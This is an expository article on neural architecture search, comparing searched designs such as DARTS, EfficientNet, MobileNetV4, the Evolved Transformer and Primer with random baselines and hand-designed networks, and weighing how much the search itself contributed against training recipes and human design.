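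In the rerun, DARTS still beat random search with shared weights, but only by 0.07 points, less than the variation between training runs of a single network. Its lead is probably a little larger, because the 2.85% for random search was the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92% and ranged up to 3.00%. Random search also produced a bigger network, and Li and Talwalkar had tuned the method by hand. Its four trials averaged 3.45% with the settings DARTS used and 3.03% with the final settings.

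On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, beating DARTS at 55.9, though a second run reached only 56.5. An LSTM with a hand-designed output layer did better than both, at 54.4. The new methods' main advantage over the old ones was therefore that they scored architectures with less computation, and the controller and the blended operations added little.

Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from the main machine-learning conferences of 2018 and 2019. Nobody could have reproduced any of them exactly, because none had released the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Six had released their search code. Li and Talwalkar could not match the perplexity that Pham and colleagues had published for their best recurrent cell, even when they trained the same cell with the released code. They roughly matched the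 DARTS results, but found that these depended heavily on chance. Of their four DARTS searches, the one whose cell ranked best after 100 passes through the training data ranked worst after 600.

### Comparing searches with the average random design

Yu and colleagues compared each search method with a single random design, a weaker baseline than random search, which keeps the best of many. They repeated the comparison with ten seeds and trained every design in full. On Penn Treebank, the random designs had an average perplexity of 60.1. ENAS averaged 59.9, DARTS 60.6, and NAO, a method that learns to predict which designs will do well, 62.0. The random designs were the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with about 2 or more for the search methods.

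On CIFAR-10, random designs averaged 96.44% accuracy, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.79% and NAO 96.86%. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly outperformed random sampling. That is too harsh, because their own significance tests on images show that chance alone would produce leads as large as those of ENAS and NAO only about 1% of the time or less. But the leads are small, at most about 0.4 percentage points.

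Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test, with eight search methods on five image datasets. For each pairing of method and dataset, they used the same code to train eight designs from the search and eight random ones from the same search space, then compared the averages. The searched designs did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 pairings, and the average improvement over all 40 works out to 0.14%. Only P-DARTS beat the random designs on every dataset. Results varied more on the other four datasets than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the inventors of most of the methods had tuned them on CIFAR-10.

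To find out why the differences were so small, Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space. They scored between 96.18% and 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is within one standard deviation of the average. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the scores by only 0.18 points, so the good results came mainly from the wiring plan that people had fixed in advance.

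Chance also affected the ranking. When the team retrained 32 of the designs with a different seed, accuracy shifted by 0.13 points on average, and about a quarter of all pairs changed order. A search that tests each design only once in such a space therefore ranks them largely by chance.

The training recipe affected accuracy far more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs with increasingly sophisticated recipes, adding cutout, longer training, wider layers and other known improvements. The best recipe beat the plainest by over 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was about 0.7 points. With the best recipe, one of the random designs reached 98.15% accuracy, a quarter of a point below the record.

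### Tables of every answer

Repeating a search often enough to average out luck was still expensive. Li and Talwalkar spent several months and tens of thousands of dollars on their experiments. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) removed that cost for one small search space. They listed every distinct cell with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation, about 423,000 in all. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths, which took more than 100 years of processor time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anyone can now test a search method by looking up accuracies in their table of results, which takes milliseconds, and repeat the test with as many seeds as they like.

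Most of the cells score above 90%. The best reaches 94.32%, against 93.12% for a cell modelled on ResNet, a standard hand-designed network. Ying and colleagues estimate that a random draw has about one chance in 50,000 of matching the best cell, within the noise. They also found that similar cells have similar accuracies, which favours methods that improve a good design step by step, as evolution does.

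Yu and colleagues used the table to separate the effect of the search strategy from that of weight sharing. They calculated the chance that the best of ten searches beats the best of ten random draws. With shared weights, it was 7% for ENAS, 24% for DARTS and 62% for NAO. When ENAS and NAO learned from the true accuracies in the table instead, their chances rose to 90% and 92%. This is the best evidence from the period that search strategies can work. It also means that weight sharing saved money but degraded the information the strategies needed. Outside a table, getting each true accuracy requires a full training run.

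Later benchmarks tested search methods more broadly. NAS-Bench-201 covers three image datasets and has 15,625 cells, according to *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023), though White and colleagues count only 6,466 distinct ones. The DARTS search space is far too large to train in full, so another benchmark uses a model fitted to 60,000 trained designs to predict the accuracy of the others. TransNAS-Bench-101 covers seven vision tasks. These benchmarks made comparisons largely repeatable, but only for small networks in search spaces designed by people.

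### The case for search

Designing a search space in which almost any architecture works is an achievement. An engineer can skip the search, pick a cell at random from the DARTS space and still get about 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues took the strength of their random baseline as a sign of how much the design of the space matters. But people designed that space, so its quality is a weak argument for automated design.

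The evidence for weight sharing is stronger on harder problems. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) describes TuNAS, a more careful weight-sharing method, and tests it on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10. TuNAS beat random search significantly, and its lead grew in larger search spaces. This fits the earlier results, because a strategy's advantage can only be measured where designs differ by more than the noise. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, also describes random search as eventually finding any good design, but less efficiently than evolution, reinforcement learning or weight sharing.

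### Results from 2025 and 2026

Random baselines are common in new work. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) calls random search the simplest baseline, but a competitive one. *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks* (2025) includes a control that changes its architecture at random during training, to separate the benefit of searching from that of variety alone.

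Random search still sometimes performs as well as more sophisticated methods. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, whose system uses a language model, compares search algorithms within one search space, with the same starting design and training recipe. Regularized evolution won on three tasks and random search on three others. Random search probably did well because good designs were common in that space. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, makes the broader claim that random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget. Its argument is mainly about grid search, which tries evenly spaced combinations and wastes trials varying settings that hardly matter, and does not carry over to evolution or gradient descent, which learn from earlier trials.

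In other papers, guided search does better than random choice. On microscope images of diseased tissue, *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) finds that random search is a strong baseline, but that a weight-sharing method and an improved evolutionary search consistently beat it. *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the design its search chose did better than the average of ten random designs. Yu and colleagues also used this easier comparison.

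*Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) reports the widest gap. Random search found a network with a test loss of 0.88, much worse than the 0.57 of a U-Net, a standard hand-designed network. Four versions of tree search, which builds a design one decision at a time and explores the promising branches further, did better than random search. Only one of them found a network that beat the U-Net, with a loss of 0.54 and 48,000 weights compared with the U-Net's 120,000. Each loss is a single figure with no spread over seeds, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.03 lead over the U-Net is real.

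## EfficientNet: search, scaling and training recipe

Yang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the training recipe changed a network's accuracy far more than the search did. EfficientNet raises the same question of how much the search contributed, this time on ImageNet. Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google published this family of eight networks in 2019, and the largest matched the accuracy of the best existing network with about an eighth of its weights. An automated search produced the smallest network, but people devised the rule for enlarging it and most of the recipe for training it.

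### A reward for accuracy and speed

The search method came from MnasNet, an earlier Google project to design networks for phones. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, wanted networks that were fast as well as accurate, and they distrusted the usual estimate of speed, which counts the arithmetic operations needed for one image. The phone-sized NASNet needs 564 million multiply-adds, and MobileNet, a hand-designed network, needs 575 million. Yet on a Google Pixel phone NASNet took 183 milliseconds and MobileNet 113. The team therefore ran every candidate on a real phone and put the measured time into the reward:

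R(m) = ACC(m) × [LAT(m)/T]^w, with w = −0.07

ACC(m) is the accuracy of network m, LAT(m) is its latency (the time it takes to process an image), and T is the target latency. The exponent w comes from the rule of thumb that doubling the latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. Tan and colleagues chose w so that such a change leaves the reward the same, and solving 1.05 × 2^w = 1 gives w ≈ −0.07. If the target is 75 milliseconds, a network with 75% accuracy at 75 milliseconds gets the same reward as one with 78.7% at 150.

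The search space consisted of variations on MobileNetV2, another hand-designed phone network. It divided the network into blocks that could differ from one another, unlike NASNet's repeated cells. For each block, the controller chose the type of convolution, the filter size (3×3 or 5×5), the kind of skip connection and whether to add squeeze-and-excitation, which strengthens or weakens each channel according to the channels' average values. The number of layers could differ from MobileNetV2's by one, and the number of channels by a quarter.

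The search used NASNet's controller and tried about 8,000 networks in 4.5 days on 64 TPUs, training each for five passes through ImageNet itself. CIFAR-10 no longer worked as a proxy task, because enlarging a network for a larger task also changes its latency.

MnasNet reached 75.2% accuracy at 78 milliseconds, while an enlarged MobileNetV2 reached 74.7% at 143 milliseconds. A further experiment separated the effect of the reward from that of the search space. With the new reward and NASNet's old space, the search found a network with 72.0% accuracy at 100 milliseconds. Switching to the new space, which people had designed, added 3.2 points and saved another 22 milliseconds. The new space therefore accounted for all of the accuracy gain over NASNet's 74.0%.

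### From B0 to B7

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, reused this search space but had no particular device in mind, so they went back to counting operations:

R(m) = ACC(m) × [FLOPS(m)/T]^w, with w = −0.07 and T = 400 million

FLOPS(m) is the number of multiply-adds per image. The winning network, B0, has 5.3 million weights, needs 390 million operations and reaches 77.1% accuracy. B0 closely resembles MnasNet and consists mainly of 16 MBConv blocks in seven stages. MBConv comes from MobileNetV2. In each block, a 1×1 convolution expands the number of channels, usually sixfold, a depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, and another 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels again. The search determined settings such as the filter size, the number of layers and the number of channels in each stage.

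The search ended there, and a formula produced the seven larger networks, B1 to B7. A network can grow in depth (more layers), width (more channels) or resolution (larger input images), and Tan and Le found that growing only one of them soon brings diminishing returns. Their compound scaling rule grows all three together:

depth × α^φ, width × β^φ, resolution × γ^φ, with α · β² · γ² ≈ 2

The engineer picks φ according to the computing power available. Doubling the depth doubles the number of operations, but doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it, which is why their coefficients are squared. Each unit increase in φ roughly doubles the operations. A small grid search around B0 gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15.

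For one step, φ = 1, B0's image size increases from 224 to 224 × 1.15 ≈ 258 pixels. A stage with 4 layers of 192 channels grows to 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 layers, rounded to 5, with 192 × 1.1 ≈ 211 channels each. The number of operations increases by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.92, from 0.39 to 0.75 billion. At φ = 7, the formula gives 596 pixels and 37.5 billion operations, very close to the published B7's 600 pixels and 37 billion. B1 and B2 match the formula less closely. B1 takes 240-pixel images, which is only half a step, and B2 takes 260-pixel images, about one step, but needs 1.0 billion operations instead of 0.75 billion.

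Tan and Le measured the scaling rule's contribution by enlarging B0 to about 1.8 billion operations in four ways. Scaling depth alone gave 79.0% accuracy, width alone 78.9%, resolution alone 79.1%, and all three together 81.1%, so the rule added about 2 points. On the hand-designed ResNet-50, it added 0.7. Scaling from B0 to B7 raised accuracy from 77.1% to 84.3% without further search, but B7 uses about 95 times as many operations per image.

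Tan and Le fitted the constants on the smallest network as a compromise. They thought fitting them around a large one might work better but would take too much computation. The MnasNet project had already shown that a new search can beat scaling. For a target of 22 milliseconds, shrinking the existing MnasNet gave 64.1% accuracy, and a new search gave 66.0% at nearly the same speed.

The third ingredient was the training recipe. It included dropout, which switches off random channels, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers. Tan and Le increased dropout for the larger networks. They also used AutoAugment, a set of distortions for the training images that was itself learned automatically, so only part of the recipe was designed by hand. Tan and Le credited their gains to the architecture, the scaling and the training settings together.

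### EfficientNet against its rivals in 2019

| Network | Base design | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Weights (millions) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | searched | 77.1 | 5.3 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50 | by hand | 76.0 | 26 | 4.1 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | searched | 79.1 | 7.8 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-152 | by hand | 77.8 | 60 | 11 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | searched | 82.9 | 19 | 4.2 |
| NASNet | searched | 82.7 | 89 | 24 |
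| SENet | by hand | 82.7 | 146 | 42 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | searched | 84.3 | 66 | 37 |
| GPipe | searched (an enlarged AmoebaNet) | 84.3 | 557 | not given |

After further training on eight other image datasets, EfficientNets set records on five of them, using on average about a tenth as many weights as the previous best networks.

On a single CPU core, B1 ran 5.7 times as fast as ResNet-152, and B7 ran 6.1 times as fast as GPipe. B1 needs 16 times fewer operations than ResNet-152, so even on a CPU the speedup was much smaller than the reduction in arithmetic. The accuracies in the table are not directly comparable either, because Tan and Le took the other models' figures from earlier papers, and the ResNets, which date from 2015, were trained with much older recipes.

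### EfficientNetV2

In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021) tried to make EfficientNet faster to train. One problem was that depthwise convolutions run slowly in the early layers. A block called Fused-MBConv, introduced at Google in 2019, replaces the expansion and the depthwise convolution with one ordinary 3×3 convolution. Tan and Le put it into the early stages of B4. The number of operations rose from 4.5 to 7.5 billion, yet each TPU core processed 362 images a second instead of 262. When they used the block in every stage, the speed fell to 254 images a second and accuracy dropped by more than a percentage point.

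They left the choice of the right mixture to a new search with a new reward:

R = A · S^(−0.07) · P^(−0.05)

A is the accuracy, S is the time one training step takes, and P is the number of weights. The search covered a reduced set of variations on EfficientNet, which Tan and Le considered small enough for random search to be an adequate alternative to reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 1,000 networks and trained each for about ten passes through the training data. The winning network has fused blocks in its early stages, ordinary MBConv blocks in its later ones, and only 3×3 filters.

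Tan and Le made the other changes by hand. They capped the image size at 480 pixels and put most of the larger versions' extra layers in the later stages. They also introduced progressive learning, which starts training with small images and weak regularization, then gradually increases the image size and regularization strength.

The medium-sized network, V2-M, reached 85.1% accuracy after 13 hours of training on 32 TPU cores. B7 had taken 139 hours to reach 84.7%, so V2-M trained about 11 times as fast. Tan and Le then trained B7 with progressive learning, which took 54 hours and gave 85.0%. The recipe therefore sped up training by a factor of 2.6, and the new network by a further factor of 4.1. The search accounts for only part of the second factor, since the new network also includes the fused block and the cap on image size.

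### Older designs with modern training

One way to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe is to train every network in the same simple way. Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues did this with EfficientNets and their own RegNets in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020). They trained every network for 100 passes over the training data, with weight decay as the only regularization, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both families.

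Researchers at Facebook developed RegNets with a half-automated method. They briefly trained hundreds of random designs, looked for patterns among the good ones and used those patterns to narrow the search space. For each network size, they took the best of 25 random designs from the narrowed space. In the resulting networks, the number of channels grows roughly in a straight line from the first block to the last.

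| EfficientNet | Accuracy (%) | Time (ms) | RegNet with similar operations | Accuracy (%) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 75.1 | 34 | RegNetY-400MF | 74.1 | 19 |
| B2 | 76.6 | 68 | RegNetY-800MF | 76.3 | 22 |
| B3 | 77.5 | 114 | RegNetY-1.6GF | 78.0 | 39 |
| B5 | 78.5 | 504 | RegNetY-8.0GF | 79.9 | 113 |

The times are for 64 images on an Nvidia V100 GPU. EfficientNet led by 1 point at the smallest size, but the lead was gone by B3, and it was slower at every size. With the plain recipe, B5's error was 21.5%, slightly worse than the smaller B4's and well above the 16.7% that Tan and Le had reported. This suggests that the short schedule hurt the large EfficientNets, whose designers had relied on heavy regularization, so the comparison probably understates their accuracy.

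The opposite test is to train an old network with the modern recipe. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues, including Barret Zoph, trained ResNets with a recipe close to EfficientNet's, including its 350 passes through the data. Changes to training alone raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%, and adding two small architectural changes that were already common raised it to 83.4%. The team then worked out better ways to enlarge the network and called the result ResNet-RS.

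EfficientNet's lead in accuracy had almost disappeared. One ResNet-RS matched B6 at 84.0% and took 1.1 seconds per training step on TPUs, compared with 3.0 for B6. A larger ResNet-RS came within 0.3 points of B7. EfficientNet was still much more compact, as B6 had 3.8 times fewer weights than the ResNet-RS that matched it.

Bello and colleagues also found a proxy gap in the scaling rule. Widening a ResNet worked better than deepening it after 10 passes through the data, but deepening was clearly better after 350. A rule fitted on small networks or short runs can therefore be wrong for large networks or long runs. Compound scaling also made the images too large. When the team retrained EfficientNets with smaller images, they got a better trade-off between speed and accuracy.

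In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept ResNet-50's architecture and 224-pixel images and changed only the training, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 80.4%. EfficientNet-B2 also scored 80.4% with the same recipe, so its earlier 4-point lead disappeared. B2 still led by 0.6 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, and it has about a third as many weights as ResNet-50.

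However, Wightman and colleagues had tuned that recipe for ResNet-50, and it suited some other networks badly. B4 reached only 81.6% with it, well below its published 82.9%. They also compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer (a network that processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words). ResNet-50 won by 0.3 points when both used the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, but lost by 1.2 when both used one tuned for DeiT-S. Training two networks the same way therefore doesn't always make the comparison fair. B4's published score also remained slightly above the best they got from ResNet-152, 82.7%, and B4 used well under half the operations.

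Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, redesigned ResNet-50 by hand. A modern training recipe first raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then kept the recipe fixed and the number of operations roughly constant while adopting design choices from vision transformers one by one, such as larger filters and fewer activation functions. The result, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, so the recipe added 2.7 points and the redesign 3.2.

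For larger networks, Liu and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with the published EfficientNet figures instead of retraining those networks. One ConvNeXt matched EfficientNet-B7's accuracy of 84.3% with slightly fewer operations and processed 2.7 times as many images a second on a GPU. The large version of EfficientNetV2 scored 85.7% and used about half the operations of the best ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet alone, which scored 85.5%. When both had first trained on a set of 14 million images, the same ConvNeXt was ahead by 87.5% to 86.8%. By 2022, hand-designed networks had about caught up with the best searched ones.

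### Why fewer operations can take longer

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory as well as multiply them, and the two happen roughly in parallel, so the slower one sets the pace. Qin, Leichner and colleagues (2024), in *MobileNetV4*, estimate the running time of a network by adding up, over its layers:

layer time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

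A 3×3 depthwise convolution needs 9 multiply-adds for each output value. If numbers take 2 bytes each, the chip moves about 4 bytes, one number in and one out. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 64 channels in and out needs 576 multiply-adds per value but moves about the same 4 bytes, because it reuses each input for many outputs. (The filter weights add little when the image is large.)

Suppose a simple processor can do 2 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte. In units of that time, the ordinary layer takes 288 and the depthwise layer takes 4.5, so the time falls by the same factor of 64 as the arithmetic. If an AI chip can do 100 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte, the ordinary layer takes 5.76 units. The depthwise layer still takes 4, only 31% less, because it spends nearly all of that time waiting for memory.

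EfficientNet relies on depthwise convolutions, and compound scaling adds to the memory traffic because larger images and more layers both increase the number of intermediate values the chip has to store and fetch. B5 produces 99 million of these values per image, while the RegNet with a similar number of operations produces 18 million. This fits Radosavovic and colleagues' finding that the RegNet ran more than four times as fast. Large images also fill the chip's memory, so engineers have to train on fewer images at a time.

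The reward in EfficientNet's search was based partly on the number of operations, so the search found a network with few operations, though not necessarily a fast one. Using measured time instead, as in MnasNet and EfficientNetV2, avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the device used for the measurement.

### Searched vision networks in current use

Searched vision networks have been used most steadily on phones and other small devices. The MobileNet line, originally designed by hand, adopted search with MobileNetV3, which Google tuned for phone CPUs by combining automated search with manual improvement. Google used search again for MobileNetV4, with the weight-sharing method TuNAS. The resulting networks run on Google Pixel and Samsung phones and on Apple's AI chip. On most of the hardware that Qin and colleagues tested, no rival was both faster and more accurate than MobileNetV4.

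The division of labour between people and search has changed little since MnasNet. People designed a flexible block with two optional depthwise convolutions, and the search determined which of them to include at each point and how large to make the filters. The designers left out squeeze-and-excitation, which is slow on AI chips, and replaced EfficientNet's fixed scaling rule with a separate search for each network size.

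Human choices still produced the larger gains. In otherwise similar searches, networks reached 83.3% accuracy with the new block and 82.3% with the older MobileNetV2 block. Splitting the search into two stages, to correct a bias towards small filters, raised accuracy by 0.2 points and made the network about 5% faster. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate a larger one, raised the accuracy of the largest MobileNetV4 from 83.4% to 87%, though this also used extra training data.

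Researchers in applied fields also reuse searched networks such as EfficientNetV2, whose architecture Google searched for in 2021. *Deep Learning Approach for the Diagnosis of Pediatric Pneumonia* (2026) describes retraining the small version on children's chest X-rays, chosen for its good record on small medical datasets. *Detection Fire in Camera RGB-NIR* (2025) includes EfficientNetV2 among its methods for spotting fires in ordinary and near-infrared camera images.

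## Architecture search for language models

In 2017, a team at Google designed the transformer by hand, and it is now the architecture of nearly all large language models. Starting in 2019, other Google researchers tried to improve it with the evolutionary methods that had worked for images. Their first design lost its advantage in larger models, but some small components from this work lasted. Architecture search has since been more dependable as a way to make trained language models cheaper to run.

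A transformer is a stack of identically structured layers, each with two modules. The attention module lets each token take in information from other tokens. It multiplies the numbers that represent a token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query with the other tokens' keys and averages their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. The feed-forward module processes each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers, applies an activation function to each one, and shrinks the list back to its previous length. The original transformer used ReLU, max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero.

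### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) adapted NASNet's search space so that it also included the transformer, which gave about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ possible designs. The search started from a population of copies of the transformer, which proved essential. In trial runs, searches that started from random designs ended at an average perplexity of 5.23, worse than the transformer's 4.75. Searches that started from the transformer reached 4.50.

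The team found no adequate proxy for the full task, English–German translation, where one training run took ten hours on a TPU. Training on a fraction of the data or for a very short time did not predict how a design would do on the full task. They therefore scored candidates on the real task but stopped the weak ones early. Each candidate trained for 60,000 steps and continued only if it beat a hurdle, set at the population's average score. The best trained for 240,000 steps. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle, which cut the total from 3.6 billion training steps to 979 million, or about 1,360 TPU-days at the transformer's training speed.

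Evolution left the upper part of each cell almost unchanged. In the lower part, it added parallel branches with wide depthwise-separable convolutions, which mix information from up to 11 neighbouring tokens. It also introduced gated linear units, which multiply two transformed copies of the input together, and Swish, an activation function found in an earlier automated search at Google. The arrangement was new, but researchers had already used all these parts elsewhere.

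The Evolved Transformer's gains were largest in small models. With about 7 million weights, it scored 22.0 BLEU on English–German translation, compared with 21.3 for the transformer. With 210 to 220 million weights, its lead shrank to 0.2 points. David So and colleagues suggested that the large models were overfitting, and they got somewhat better results by making the network deeper instead of only wider. Their best model set a record of 29.8 BLEU.

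### Primer

Two years later, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched at a much lower level. Its candidates were short programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of the operations, but it could be built from them. This gave the search more freedom than NASNet's space, where almost any design works, but many more candidates failed. Of random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the search again had to start from copies of the transformer.

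The search scored each model by the perplexity it reached in a fixed amount of computing time, nominally 24 hours on a TPU. A change that slowed down each training step could therefore still improve the score if it reduced the number of steps needed by enough. The search used regularized evolution with hurdles and a shorter time limit, which cut the average time per candidate to 1.1 hours. The approximately 25,000 candidates took roughly 1,150 TPU-days in total.

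Two changes accounted for most of the improvement:

- Squared ReLU replaces max(x, 0) with max(x, 0)² in the feed-forward module, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −2 still gives 0.
- A small depthwise convolution follows the computation of the queries, keys and values. It mixes each number with the corresponding numbers of the two previous tokens.

The winning program also contained changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and one that generally made results worse, computing the queries from the keys. Researchers had to test the changes one by one to find the useful ones. They recommended Primer-EZ, a transformer with only the two main changes.

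The best-known claim for Primer is that it reached the same perplexity as the architecture of T5, a 2019 Google language model, with 4.2 times less compute. The team also compared it with a strengthened transformer that used SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward module that uses Swish, and a simpler form of normalization. All three models had about 537 million weights.

| Perplexity reached | T5 design (TPU-hours) | Strengthened transformer (TPU-hours) | Primer (TPU-hours) |
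|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

To reach a perplexity of 13.25, the T5 design needed 3.4 times as much compute as the strengthened transformer, and Primer needed only 17% less than the strengthened transformer. To reach 12.69, Primer needed half as much compute as the strengthened transformer. The saving depends on the target because a model of fixed size improves ever more slowly, so the weaker design needs much more training to make the last small gains. David So and colleagues themselves warned that training the baseline for longer than necessary can inflate such figures.

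In the largest experiment, with 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched an ordinary transformer using a third of the compute, but the experiment did not include the strengthened transformer. On a different task, filling in missing words with a model that has separate stacks of layers for reading the input and writing the output, Primer only matched the strengthened transformer.

### Testing the changes elsewhere

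Another Google team had already asked why so few proposed improvements to the transformer had caught on. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million weights, and most variants had about as many weights or used about as many operations as the baseline. They trained each model on web text with the same settings, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each design from scratch on English–German translation.

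Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The Evolved Transformer had a higher final loss than the transformer, at 1.863 against 1.838. It did better on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, at 73.7 against 71.7, but much worse on summarization, at 10.8 against 17.8. In translation, the task it had been evolved for, both scored 26.6 BLEU. It also ran 12% fewer training steps per second, although each step needed 11% fewer operations.

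A design may need its own settings, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of another variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the ordinary transformer. The team also asked the inventors of 12 changes to review the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The changes that helped were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase as the test. The Evolved Transformer came from a different codebase, so its original lead may have depended partly on details of that code.

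Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, examined the effect of size. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, and found that the best architecture at one size was often not the best at another. The ordinary transformer improved most reliably as it grew. Their SuperGLUE scores for the Evolved Transformer show its early lead turning into a deficit:

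| Size | Transformer weights | Evolved Transformer weights | Transformer score | Evolved Transformer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 19 million | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 million | 79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 223 million | 218 million | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 738 million | 1.0 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 2.2 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The two models' weight counts do not match exactly at each size. The Evolved Transformer led only at sizes where it had more weights. It fell behind at XL, where it had a quarter fewer, but also at the large size, where it had about a third more. Individual scores are noisy, since a transformer with gated units was 4.0 points behind the ordinary one at the large size and 1.4 ahead at XL. The losses in pretraining (the first, general stage of training) support the overall trend, with the Evolved Transformer slightly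 ahead at the tiny size and 0.06 behind at XL. Evolution had scored its candidates on models of roughly the small size, so this is a proxy gap that appeared only when others built much larger models.

### Swish, SwiGLU and squared ReLU

Swish has probably had the widest use of anything these searches found. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built candidate functions by applying simple operations, such as squaring or taking the sine, to an input x and combining the results, for example by adding or multiplying them. They tried every function in the small search spaces and used a reinforcement-learning controller for spaces of about 10¹² functions. Each candidate replaced ReLU in a small image network that trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Simple functions consistently beat complicated ones, and the team chose this one:

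Swish(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant β in Swish can be fixed or learned. With β = 1, an input of 2 gives 1.76 and an input of −2 gives −0.24, so Swish resembles a smooth ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised the ImageNet accuracy of the mobile version of NASNet by 0.9 percentage points.

Elfwing and colleagues proposed the most common form of Swish, with β fixed at 1, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged this work when they presented Swish eight months later, although *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search. In Ramachandran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, fixing β at 1 worked at least as well as learning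 it on all three networks, though learning β helped some other models.

Language models mostly use Swish inside SwiGLU. Noam Shazeer proposed this combination by hand in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). It computes

(Swish(xW₁) ⊗ xW₂)W₃

Here x is the list of numbers for one token, the three Ws are learned matrices, and ⊗ multiplies two lists position by position, so one branch can scale the other up or down. Shazeer offered no explanation for the design's success and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood.

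SwiGLU was the most widely used gated unit in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites the Qwen3 technical report for the use of SwiGLU in the dense models of that Chinese family. It also tests a model from Google's Gemma family that uses GeGLU, which replaces Swish with the hand-designed function GELU.

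The results from Narang and colleagues make it possible to separate Swish from the gating:

| Feed-forward module | Final loss |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.847 |
| Gated, with ReLU | 1.803 |
| Gated, with no activation function | 1.798 |
| Gated, with GELU (GeGLU) | 1.792 |
| Gated, with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 |

Swish alone did not lower the loss. Gating without any activation function gave about four fifths of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, and GELU did nearly as well as Swish in the gated module. Most of SwiGLU's improvement therefore came from gating, a human invention, rather than from Swish.

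Squared ReLU is more plausibly a discovery of the search. Mathematicians and engineers had studied such functions before, but So and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration that they were useful in transformers. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it against SwiGLU in later, Llama-style language models. In models with 1.2 billion weights, squared ReLU averaged 48.8% on 12 benchmarks and SwiGLU averaged 48.3%. The difference was not significant after correction for the 19 changes tested. Only two of the 19 improved results significantly, and one of those failed to train in a model with 3 billion weights.

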